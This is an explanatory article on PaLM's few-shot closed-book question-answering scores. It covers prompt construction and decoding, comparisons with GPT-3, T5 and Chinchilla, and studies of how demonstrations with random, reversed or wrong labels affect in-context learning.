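# Few-shot question answering in PaLM and what such tests show about language models

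## Background: PaLM and the closed-book exam

PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, is a large language model that Google announced in April 2022. Google tested it on hundreds of tasks, including sets of factual questions taken from trivia quizzes and search engine queries. PaLM answered these from memory, without documents or a search tool, after being shown a few worked examples in the text before the question. Withholding documents and providing worked examples both came out of research from the previous three years, and PaLM's scores are hard to interpret without knowing that research.

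### Language models, pretraining and prompts

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating the process to produce whole sentences. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

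Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on a very large collection of text. Write the text as tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the parameters as θ. Training changes θ in small steps so as to raise the sum

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

which grows when the network gives a higher probability to the token that in fact came next. Nobody enters facts into the model one by one. But a network that gives a high probability to "1882" after "Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January" predicts better than one that does not, so facts end up in the parameters as a by-product of prediction. The sum has no term for truth, however, and an error that many web pages repeat counts the same as a fact that many web pages repeat.

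A pretrained model can be adapted to a particular task by fine-tuning or prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, set out the terms that researchers use for these methods. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters through further training on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. In prompting, the user gives the model a text to continue, called the prompt, and the parameters stay the same. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, which in question answering is a question with its answer, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that the model could take in at once. Any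 change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

Eighty thousand fine-tuning questions and answers contain many facts, some of which may help a model on a test of knowledge. A few dozen demonstrations can show the model what sort of answer is wanted, but they contain few facts, so the knowledge behind a few-shot model's correct answers must come almost entirely from pretraining.

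### Answering without the book

In most earlier work on question answering, the system had text to read. In the easiest version, reading comprehension, the model receives a passage that contains the answer. Roberts and Raffel (2020), in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, give the example of asking when Hurricane Connie occurred and supplying a Wikipedia article about it, so that the model only has to find the date in the article. In a harder version, the system has to search for the passage itself, sometimes in a large collection. *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) describes a collection of 21,015,324 passages, each 100 words long, from the English Wikipedia of December 2018.

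Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, also removed the collection of documents. They compared a system that searches to a student in an open-book exam, and a model that must answer from its parameters to a student in a closed-book exam, who has to memorise everything relevant beforehand. They therefore called the task "closed-book question answering".

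Before then, there was little sign that the approach would work. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly answered 4.1% of one set of Google queries without fine-tuning. According to *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019), a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question (who, what, where) got 1.0% right.

### Three sets of questions

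Roberts and colleagues used three data sets, which became the standard closed-book tests. Other researchers had compiled them for systems that read documents or query a database. Roberts and colleagues kept the questions and answers and ignored the supporting documents.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collects 95,956 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions average 14 words and often combine several clues. One asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions to entertain one another and had no particular document in front of them, so the wording seldom follows that of any source. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.

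Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from anonymised Google queries of eight words or more that several users had entered within a short period. They kept a query if it looked like a question and if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five search results. About 50 annotators then looked for the answer on that page, spending an average of 80 seconds on each question. One query is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", and the annotated answer is "jet-black". The public release has 307,373 training questions, but annotators found a short answer, or a yes or no, for only 36% of the examples. Closed-book tests use a subset of the questions with short answers.

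WebQuestions is older and smaller. Berant, Chou and colleagues introduced it in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (2013). They started with "Where was Barack Obama born?", entered it into Google's autocomplete service with parts removed, and took the five suggestions. They repeated this with the new questions until they had a million. They then sent 100,000 to online workers, who were paid three cents a question and had to choose each answer from the relevant page of Freebase, a large public database of facts about people, places and things. At least two workers agreed exactly on 6,642 questions, and the published set has 5,810. The restriction to Freebase left some odd answers. The listed answer to "What is James Madison most famous for?" is "President of the United States", though Berant and colleagues thought that writing the Bill of Rights would have been better.

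Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, list the sizes of the closed-book versions:

| Data set | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 11,313 |
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 3,610 |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | 2,032 |

One percentage point on WebQuestions is about 20 questions, so small differences between models on that set mean little. All three sets also lean towards facts recorded in an encyclopedia or a popular database, and two of them lean towards facts that many people search for. A model could do well on all three and still have large gaps in its knowledge of other facts.

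### What T5 scored

Roberts and colleagues tested Google's T5 in four sizes, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. Its pretraining differed slightly from next-token prediction. The training program removed short spans from web text, and the network learned to fill them in, as in "President Franklin ___ born ___ January 1882". For each data set, they then fine-tuned the model to answer from the question alone and tested it on questions they had held back. They counted an answer as right if it matched a listed answer, ignoring capitalization, articles, punctuation and extra spaces. This measure is called exact match, and the scores below are percentages of exact matches. The TriviaQA scores are for its development set (questions set aside for checking models before a final test).

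| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5, 11 billion, with extra pretraining | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Best search-based system in the comparison | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Larger models scored higher on every question set, but the gains varied. A fiftyfold increase in parameters added 18.5 points on TriviaQA and fewer than 7 on Natural Questions. The extra pretraining was 100,000 more steps of filling in a missing name or date in Wikipedia sentences, which is close to practicing for a quiz. It also helped most on TriviaQA.

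T5's original pretraining included some question-answering exercises alongside plain text, which may have helped its scores. Roberts and colleagues therefore tested a second family of T5 models that had seen only unlabelled text, and these scored about the same. The largest of them, after the same extra pretraining, reached 42.8% on WebQuestions, answering about eight more questions correctly than the best search-based system. Roberts and Raffel report that T5 also beat its developers at pub trivia.

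The scores probably understate how often T5 was right. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of its answers to Natural Questions that the automatic procedure had marked wrong, and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. In the other cases, T5 had phrased a correct answer differently or given a correct answer that the annotators had not listed, or the question had no definite answer without a date or other context. Correcting for these cases raised the model's accuracy from the mid-thirties to 57.8%.

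They also acknowledged the method's drawbacks. Unlike a search-based system, which can usually point to the passage it used, T5 gives no source for its answers. When it lacks a fact, it tends to produce a realistic-looking answer anyway, which researchers call a hallucination. Nothing in pretraining guarantees that a model will learn a given fact, and its owners cannot directly correct or delete one afterwards. The three data sets also measure mainly knowledge of trivia.

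Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, with only demonstrations in its prompt, reached 71.2% on TriviaQA, higher than any earlier fine-tuned closed-book model. A sufficiently large model can therefore recall much of what it has stored without fine-tuning. But GPT-3 was about 16 times the size of the largest T5, so the comparison does not establish that prompting is the better method.

### PaLM

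PaLM followed the same approach with a larger model. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), Google's announcement of 4 April 2022, describes a "dense decoder-only" Transformer with 540 billion parameters. The Transformer is the standard network design for language models. "Decoder-only" means that the network predicts each token from the tokens before it, and "dense" means that all the parameters take part in every prediction. Google trained the model on 6,144 of its own chips, the largest such configuration it had used until then. It also trained versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters to see the effect of size alone.

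PaLM's training text contained 780 billion tokens. This is towards the lower end of current practice, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion. Social media conversations made up half of the text, and the rest included web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles and computer code (5% of the total). About 22% of the text was in languages other than English.

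Google used an automatic filter to choose web pages for PaLM's training data, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild that filter from the published description. The rebuilt filter is a small classifier trained to tell Wikipedia articles, books and a selected set of web pages from ordinary web text, and it keeps pages that resemble the first group. The selection therefore favoured encyclopedic prose, and the three question sets mostly test encyclopedic facts. Nothing about this is improper, but it gives a model like PaLM some advantage on closed-book trivia.

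Google's headline claim was that PaLM beat the few-shot results of earlier large models, including GPT-3 and several from Google and DeepMind, on 28 of 29 widely used English tasks. The tasks included closed-book question answering, reading comprehension, sentence completion and common-sense reasoning. The claim compares PaLM only with other prompted models, not with systems that were fine-tuned or had a search tool. The number of wins also doesn't show how many answers PaLM got right. PaLM's scores on the individual question sets are more informative on both points.

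PaLM was available as a product only briefly. Google first gave outsiders access in March 2023, when it opened the model to a limited number of developers, and it announced PaLM 2 two months later. *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) said the new model powered more than 25 products and features, including the chatbot Bard, and acknowledged that progress is "not as simple as 'bigger is better'". In *Google Research at I/O 2023*, Manyika and Dean (2023) credited PaLM 2's gains to a better mixture of training text, fine-tuning on instructions, and compute-optimal scaling, which means dividing a fixed amount of computation well between the size of the model and the amount of text. Press reports said PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which would make it smaller than PaLM but trained on far more text. Google disclosed much less about PaLM 2 than it had about PaLM.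 *Dolma* (2024) notes that Google described the size of the training data only as larger than PaLM's. Google then replaced the PaLM line with Gemini, which was already in training when PaLM 2 appeared.

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly for several reasons. It may have stored the fact in a form it can use whenever the fact is needed, made a lucky guess, seen that exact question in its training text, or learned the fact under only one wording. Li and colleagues give an example of the last case, in which a model correctly completes one sentence about who directed the film *War Horse* (Steven Spielberg) but names Keanu Reeves when the sentence is worded differently. Exact match gives full credit in all these cases, which raises the question of what a high score shows about a model's knowledge and how far to trust its next answer.

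## From prompt to answer, and PaLM's scores

A few-shot score comes from a program that repeats the same steps for every test question. The program builds a prompt, has the model continue it, cuts an answer out of the continuation and compares that answer with a list of accepted answers. Researchers choose details such as the number of demonstrations and where to cut, and these choices alone can change a model's score.

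### Building the prompt

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the data set's training questions, which they used only as a source of examples. They separated the demonstrations with one or two line breaks. GPT-3 received 64 demonstrations on each of the three question sets. More demonstrations usually but not always raised the score, so Brown and colleagues tried several numbers on a development set where they could and used the best one for the final test.

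Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, print a shorter TriviaQA prompt. They used it with much smaller models than PaLM, but it follows the usual pattern. It has five demonstrations:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| In which decade did Billboard magazine first publish an American hit chart? | 30s |
| What is Bruce Willis' real first name? | Walter |
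| Which city does David Soul come from? | Chicago |
| Which William wrote the novel Lord of the Flies? | Golding |
| Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born? | York |

In the prompt these form one continuous text, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. The program adds the test question in the same form and ends the prompt with "A:". Suppose the test question is "Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting?", also from TriviaQA. All five earlier answers were a single word, so a short answer such as "Vitamin K" is a far more likely continuation than a paragraph about blood.

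However, a pretrained model does not stop after the answer. A new question follows every answer in the prompt, so a model that predicts well will write "Vitamin K" and then make up another quiz question. The program therefore has to cut the text at a stop mark. In a TriviaQA test with 32 demonstrations, *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) kept everything up to the first line break, comma or full stop. That rule works for "Chicago" but would shorten "J. R. R. Tolkien" to "J". The program then checks whether the remaining text exactly matches one of the listed answers.

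The term "few-shot" therefore covers quite different prompts. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) tested models on Natural Questions with both 5 and 64 demonstrations to allow comparison with PaLM and other recent models.

### Choosing the tokens

At each step, the network gives a numerical score to every token in its vocabulary. PaLM's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, as Driess, Xia and colleagues note in *PaLM-E* (2023), which describes a robot-control system built on PaLM. If x is the text so far and s(v | x) is the score of token v, the probability of v is

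p(v | x) = exp(s(v | x)) / Σᵤ exp(s(u | x)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1, so a token can gain only if others lose. A token whose score is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

An answer usually has several tokens, y₁ to yₙ, and the model predicts each from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. With x now standing for the prompt, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

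p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the model gives "Vitamin" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "K" 0.6 and "C" 0.3 (these numbers are invented). "Vitamin K" then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and "Vitamin C" has 0.27. A model with slightly different parameters could reverse the order. In Chen and colleagues' example, OPT, an openly available model with 2.7 billion parameters, answers "Vitamin C".

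A program can't compare all possible answers, because there is no limit to their length. The simplest shortcut, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step, but this can miss the most probable answer. For example, if the most probable first token has a probability of 0.5 and its best continuation has a probability of 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.20. Another answer might start with a token of probability 0.4 but have a continuation of probability 0.9, which gives 0.36. Beam search makes such misses less likely by keeping several partial answers at each step and comparing their overall probabilities. Brown and colleagues kept four partial answers, and Chen and colleagues kept five.

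Multiplying token probabilities also puts long answers at a disadvantage. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, gets only 0.41. Chen and colleagues correct for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which brings the figure back to 0.8. Brown and colleagues applied their own length adjustment during the search.

### PaLM's scores

Two later Google papers give PaLM's results on the individual question sets. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM a little further and used the original as a baseline. Driess and colleagues trained PaLM on images and robot data, then tested how much of its language ability it had kept. The table combines the two papers' figures for the 540-billion-parameter model, as percentages of exact matches.

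| Question set | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Natural Questions | 21.2 | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| WebQuestions | not given | 22.6 | not given |

The 81.4 appears twice because its label varies. Driess and colleagues list it as a one-shot score, while Tay and colleagues call it few-shot in their main comparison and one-shot in an appendix. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM's 72.7 on TriviaQA is likewise labeled few-shot in one paper and one-shot in the other. The "few-shot" TriviaQA runs probably used a single demonstration, but the papers don't confirm this, so the safest description of 81.4 is PaLM's score with at least one demonstration. On Natural Questions, the one-shot and few-shot scores differ, although Tay and colleagues do not state how many demonstrations produced the 36.0.

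These scores can also be compared with those of fine-tuned systems. Brown and colleagues list RAG, a fine-tuned system from 2020 that searches 21 million documents, at 68.0% on TriviaQA and 44.5% on Natural Questions. PaLM, which searched no documents, scored 13 points higher on TriviaQA but more than 8 points lower on Natural Questions. Its few-shot score on Natural Questions was also slightly below the 36.6% of the best fine-tuned T5 in the same list, a model with about one-fiftieth of PaLM's parameters.

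With one demonstration, PaLM scored 22.6% on WebQuestions and GPT-3 scored 25.3%, a difference of about 55 questions, even though PaLM had three times as many parameters. GPT-3's score rose by 16 points, to 41.5%, when it was given 64 demonstrations, which suggests that PaLM's few-shot score would also have been much higher than 22.6%.

### Size, text and computation

Driess and colleagues give one-shot scores for all three sizes of PaLM:

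| Question set | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.5 | 72.7 | 81.4 |
| Natural Questions | 10.6 | 23.1 | 29.3 |
| WebQuestions | 12.6 | 19.8 | 22.6 |

Each step is roughly an eightfold increase in size. On TriviaQA, the first step added 24 points and the second fewer than 9, and gains slowed on the other two sets as well. Scores on a fixed test tend to flatten as the easier questions run out. Very small models recall almost nothing. *Scaling Language Models*, the 2021 paper on DeepMind's Gopher, reports that a model with 44 million parameters got 1.0% on TriviaQA even with 64 demonstrations, while one with 7.1 billion got 36.1%.

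The computation needed to train a model depends on both its size and how much text it reads. Brown and colleagues estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition used in predicting, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters. For PaLM this gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which agrees with the figure in Tay and colleagues. The next table compares PaLM with GPT-3 and two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. The GPT-3 row comes from Brown and colleagues and the others from Tay and colleagues.

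| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training operations (10²¹) | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | Natural Questions, zero-shot | Natural Questions, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 314 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| Gopher | 280 | 504 | 52.8 | 63.6 | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 588 | 67.0 | 73.2 | 16.6 | 31.5 |
| PaLM 62B | 62 | 296 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 18.1 | 27.6 |
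| PaLM 540B | 540 | 2,527 | 76.9 | 81.4 | 21.2 | 36.0 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in every column with a quarter of the parameters and only 17% more computation. By the six-operations rule, Gopher was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla on about 1.4 trillion. DeepMind had used the computation to train on more text instead of building a larger network, and this clearly improved factual recall. PaLM scored 8 points higher than Chinchilla on TriviaQA and 4.5 points higher on Natural Questions, but its training took more than four times the computation.

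PaLM's training record also supports this. Tay and colleagues list one-shot scores for the 540-billion-parameter model at three stages. After 182 billion tokens, it scored 73.4% on TriviaQA and 23.2% on Natural Questions, almost the same as the finished 62-billion-parameter model. By then, the larger model had used about 590 × 10²¹ operations, twice as many as the smaller one used in its entire training. Its TriviaQA score rose to 74.4% at 329 billion tokens and 81.4% at 780 billion. Tay and colleagues believe it could have improved considerably with more text, since it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla.

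*LLaMA* (2023) describes Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model as competitive with GPT-3 and Chinchilla on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, though it is five to ten times smaller. The model scored 56.6% on TriviaQA with no demonstrations and up to 64.0% with them.

The content of the training text also matters. Gopher was larger than GPT-3 and used more computation, yet it did slightly worse on Natural Questions. *Scaling Language Models* suggests that the training data may be the reason, since GPT-3 was trained on 50% more examples from Wikipedia, where the answers to Natural Questions come from.

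Small differences between scores from different papers should be treated with some caution. *Scaling Language Models* gives Gopher 28.2% on Natural Questions and 57.2% on TriviaQA with 64 demonstrations, while Tay and colleagues give it 24.5% and 63.6%. One score is higher and the other lower, so the number of demonstrations probably doesn't explain both. TriviaQA also exists in more than one version. *LLaMA* used a filtered development set, whereas *Awakening Augmented Generation* (2024) describes the unfiltered version as the one for open-domain question answering. Since two papers can differ by about 6 points on TriviaQA for the same model, Chinchilla's 2-point lead over GPT-3 on that test is hard to interpret, but the 18-point gap between Gopher and PaLM is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

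### Why one model scores 81% and 36%

PaLM used the same parameters for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so the gap between its scores has to come from the questions, the prompts or the marking, and all three seem to contribute.

Any one clue in a TriviaQA question may be enough for a model to produce the answer. A search query usually contains one clue and asks for one detail. For example, many texts mention John Wilkes Booth, but few mention his hair color. Brown and colleagues noted that Natural Questions tends to require very fine-grained knowledge from Wikipedia and thought it might be testing the limits of how much knowledge GPT-3 could hold.

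The lists of accepted answers also differ. One TriviaQA question asks which 20th-century artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. Brown and colleagues reproduce its list of accepted answers, which includes "Duchamp" alone, several spellings of the full name, and even "R. Mutt", a name Marcel Duchamp signed on one of his works. Their example from Natural Questions asks who played Tess in the television series *Touched by an Angel*. The target answer is the actress's birth name, followed by her dates of birth and death and "known professionally as Della Reese", so the correct answer "Della Reese" does not match. According to *Awakening Augmented Generation*, the open-domain version of Natural Questions leaves out answers longer than five tokens, so this example should be unusual, but less extreme mismatches are common. *Scaling Language Models* reports that Gopher often added extra information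 and that many of its correct answers earned no credit.

When Roberts and colleagues corrected T5's score on Natural Questions, it rose by a little over 20 points. An equal correction would put PaLM's few-shot accuracy just under 60%. This is only a guess, since PaLM may have made different kinds of errors, but it suggests that marking accounts for a large part of the gap and that a substantial difference in difficulty remains.

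Adding demonstrations to the prompt raised PaLM's zero-shot score by 4.5 points on TriviaQA and 14.8 points on Natural Questions. GPT-3 also gained least on TriviaQA, where its score rose by 7 points, while its Natural Questions score doubled and its WebQuestions score nearly tripled. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in those two sets, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's pretraining data. Since demonstrations contain so few facts, PaLM must already have stored the information needed for most of the extra 530 or so Natural Questions it answered correctly.

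A wrong answer therefore does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), which tests newer models such as GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA and other sets, assumes that any correct closed-book answer reflects knowledge stored in the parameters, which is reasonable apart from lucky guesses. The uncertainty about wrong answers matters more the lower a score is. PaLM's 21.2% on Natural Questions without demonstrations would be a very poor estimate of how many of those facts it had stored.

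### Higher and lower scores from further training

Tay and colleagues raised PaLM's scores by training the finished model for another 20,000 steps on about 1.3 billion tokens from its original training mixture. This added 0.16% to the original computation and took five days on 512 chips. They called the result U-PaLM.

U-PaLM was trained on a new mix of exercises. In half of them, it received the beginning of a passage and had to continue it, much as in ordinary pretraining. A quarter used T5's exercise of restoring short missing spans, typically three tokens long. In the remaining quarter, it had to restore much longer spans or up to half of the passage. Tay and colleagues also changed the network so that each input token can draw on the input tokens after it as well as those before it.

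| Test | PaLM 540B | U-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, zero-shot | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Natural Questions, one-shot | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Natural Questions, few-shot | 36.0 | 40.1 |
| TriviaQA, zero-shot | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| TriviaQA, with demonstrations | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| WebQuestions, one-shot | 22.6 | 23.4 |

The few-shot gain on Natural Questions is by far the largest change in the table, amounting to almost 150 more correct answers out of 3,610. If the extra training had mainly added facts, the zero-shot scores should have risen too, but they hardly moved. It seems more likely that U-PaLM uses the demonstrations better, perhaps because it can process the prompt in both directions. This isn't certain, because the model saw some text again and may have picked up a few facts from it. Tay and colleagues expected little improvement on knowledge tasks, because U-PaLM had no access to new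 knowledge.

Their results from an earlier stage of training support that expectation. They gave the same treatment to a version of PaLM that had been trained on only 329 billion tokens. It averaged 66.2 over 26 language tasks, almost level with the fully trained PaLM's 66.5, but on TriviaQA it reached only 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for the full model. A few days of new exercises nearly made up for the missing text on the average task, but not on trivia, where the model apparently had to be trained on the text to learn the facts.

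Further training can also lower a model's scores. Driess and colleagues turned the three PaLM models into PaLM-E by training them mostly on images with text and some robot data. When they let this training change PaLM's parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 48.5% to 10.1% on TriviaQA and from 10.6% to 1.6% on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, the 62-billion-parameter model fell from 72.7% to 31.8%, and the largest only from 81.4% to 74.6%. When they kept PaLM's parameters fixed, its scores did not change.

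The smallest model's trivia score fell by four-fifths, and its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 57.8% to 1.4%. The model had largely lost the ability to continue a text in the expected way, and a model in that state will fail a closed-book test whatever facts remain in its parameters. The drop in its trivia score therefore doesn't show how many facts it forgot.

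## What the examples in the prompt do

A single demonstration raised PaLM's score on Natural Questions by about 8 points, even though one question with its answer supplies only one fact. A demonstration can help by showing the form of the answer, such as a bare name instead of a full sentence. It can also identify the task, if the rest of the prompt leaves that open, or supply information that the model has not stored. Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3's scores on two question sets with different numbers of demonstrations, and their results suggest that form accounts for much of the gain.

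| Question set | No demonstrations | One | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

With 64 demonstrations, GPT-3 answered about 550 more WebQuestions correctly than with none, and very few of those answers can have come from the prompt. GPT-3 also needed little help recognizing the task, since it answered 64% of the TriviaQA questions without seeing an example. The two sets differ more in the answers they accept than in the task. For the WebQuestions item about James Madison's fame, the listed answer is an office he held. The question doesn't indicate this, but 64 examples show what kind of Freebase entry the online workers tended to pick. TriviaQA accepts several spellings of many answers, so GPT-3 had less to learn from examples about the form of an answer. It also had less room to improve on TriviaQA, which probably explains part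 of why its score rose less there.

The effect of form is easier to see in LAMBADA, the last-word test. Nothing in the passage indicates that it ends after one more word, so a pretrained model also gives probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put completed examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The score fell with one example perhaps because a single example does not establish a pattern. The smallest model in the GPT-3 family lost almost 20 points in the few-shot format, so a model has to be fairly large to benefit.

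### Experiments with wrong labels

Form, task and information are hard to separate while the demonstrations are intact, so researchers have altered them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this on 26 data sets in which the model picks from a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or from several given answers. They used six models, the largest of them GPT-3, and scored each in two ways. A prompt normally had 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative".

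Random labels lowered most scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally did much better than prompts with no demonstrations at all. Further damage had larger effects:

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random labels, and texts from an unrelated source | a further 3 to 16 points lower in most cases |
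| Random English words as labels | a further 5 to 16 points lower with the usual way of scoring |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | close to the score without demonstrations, or worse |

The models mainly used the examples to identify the possible labels, the kind of text and the layout. They had already learned in pretraining to link a favorable review with the word "positive". Some individual results differed from the averages. On a set of financial news, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points when the labels in its examples were random.

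Random labels contain no rule that a model could learn, but consistently reversed labels do. A model that ignores the reversal keeps its high score, while the score of one that follows it falls toward zero, because the test still counts the ordinary label as right. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reports this test on PaLM and several OpenAI models, using tasks with two labels and 16 demonstrations for each label. With every label reversed, PaLM scored as low as 31%, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and GPT-3 fell only to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

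Lu and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that the model could learn the rule only from the demonstrations. Small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, while large models did only slightly worse. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller versions of PaLM scored close to chance, and the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it. A large model can therefore take new information from a prompt, at least when it is a simple rule.

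Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning), gave different results on the same tests. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. With reversed labels, however, no version of Flan-PaLM scored below chance. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves the learning of new labels but strengthens the model's reliance on the old meanings even more. This need not happen in every model, since text-davinci-002, which followed reversed labels best, comes from a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

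Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to restore the lost ability. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 data sets without instructions, using arbitrary numbers, words and letter combinations as labels, so the model could work out the task only from the demonstrations. They tested it on 11 other data sets. The table gives average accuracy before and after this training, where guessing would score 42.4%.

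| Flan-PaLM | Ordinary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Most of the gain from symbol tuning came where the labels had no useful meaning. The smallest model got worse at ordinary tasks. Symbol tuning also made the models 26.5 to 34.0 points better at following reversed labels, but they still followed them only about as often as they would have by guessing.

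Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversed-label test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every run, and the paper concludes from this that models of this size cannot flip their labels. But the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

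The paper's accuracy figures are more useful. On film-review sentences, the pretrained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 91.9% with eight correct demonstrations and 37.4% with eight reversed ones, which means it gave the reversed label about 63% of the time. With reversed labels, the instruction-tuned version scored 47.4% and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 81.6%. So some small models do partly reverse their answers. Most of the reversed-label scores were still falling as the number of demonstrations rose from four to eight, and Lu and colleagues had used 32.

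### From labels to facts

All of these are classification or multiple-choice tasks, in which the model picks from a few answers already in the prompt. A trivia question has no such list, so the model has to produce the answer from its parameters. Min and colleagues suspected that the examples might not need correct answers in open-ended tasks either, but they did not test this.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* that correct answers in the demonstrations matter a great deal. They drew demonstrations for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from a pool in which they had replaced some of the answers with either plausible errors written by GPT-4 or text from a different task. The scores are percentages of exact matches.

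| Answers in the pool | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 14.5 | 20.4 |
| 60% wrong but plausible | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| 60% unrelated to the question | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Unrelated answers have the wrong form as well as the wrong content, so the large drop in the last row is expected. Plausible errors keep the right form, yet with them the model's score fell by more than half on Natural Questions and by a third on WebQuestions. The model's parameters, and the facts stored in them, were the same throughout. The model was probably just continuing the text, since another wrong answer is likely in a document where most of the questions have wrong answers. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 also lost about a third of its average score over six tasks when 60% of the answers were plausible errors. Both models are far smaller than PaLM, and a larger model might react differently.

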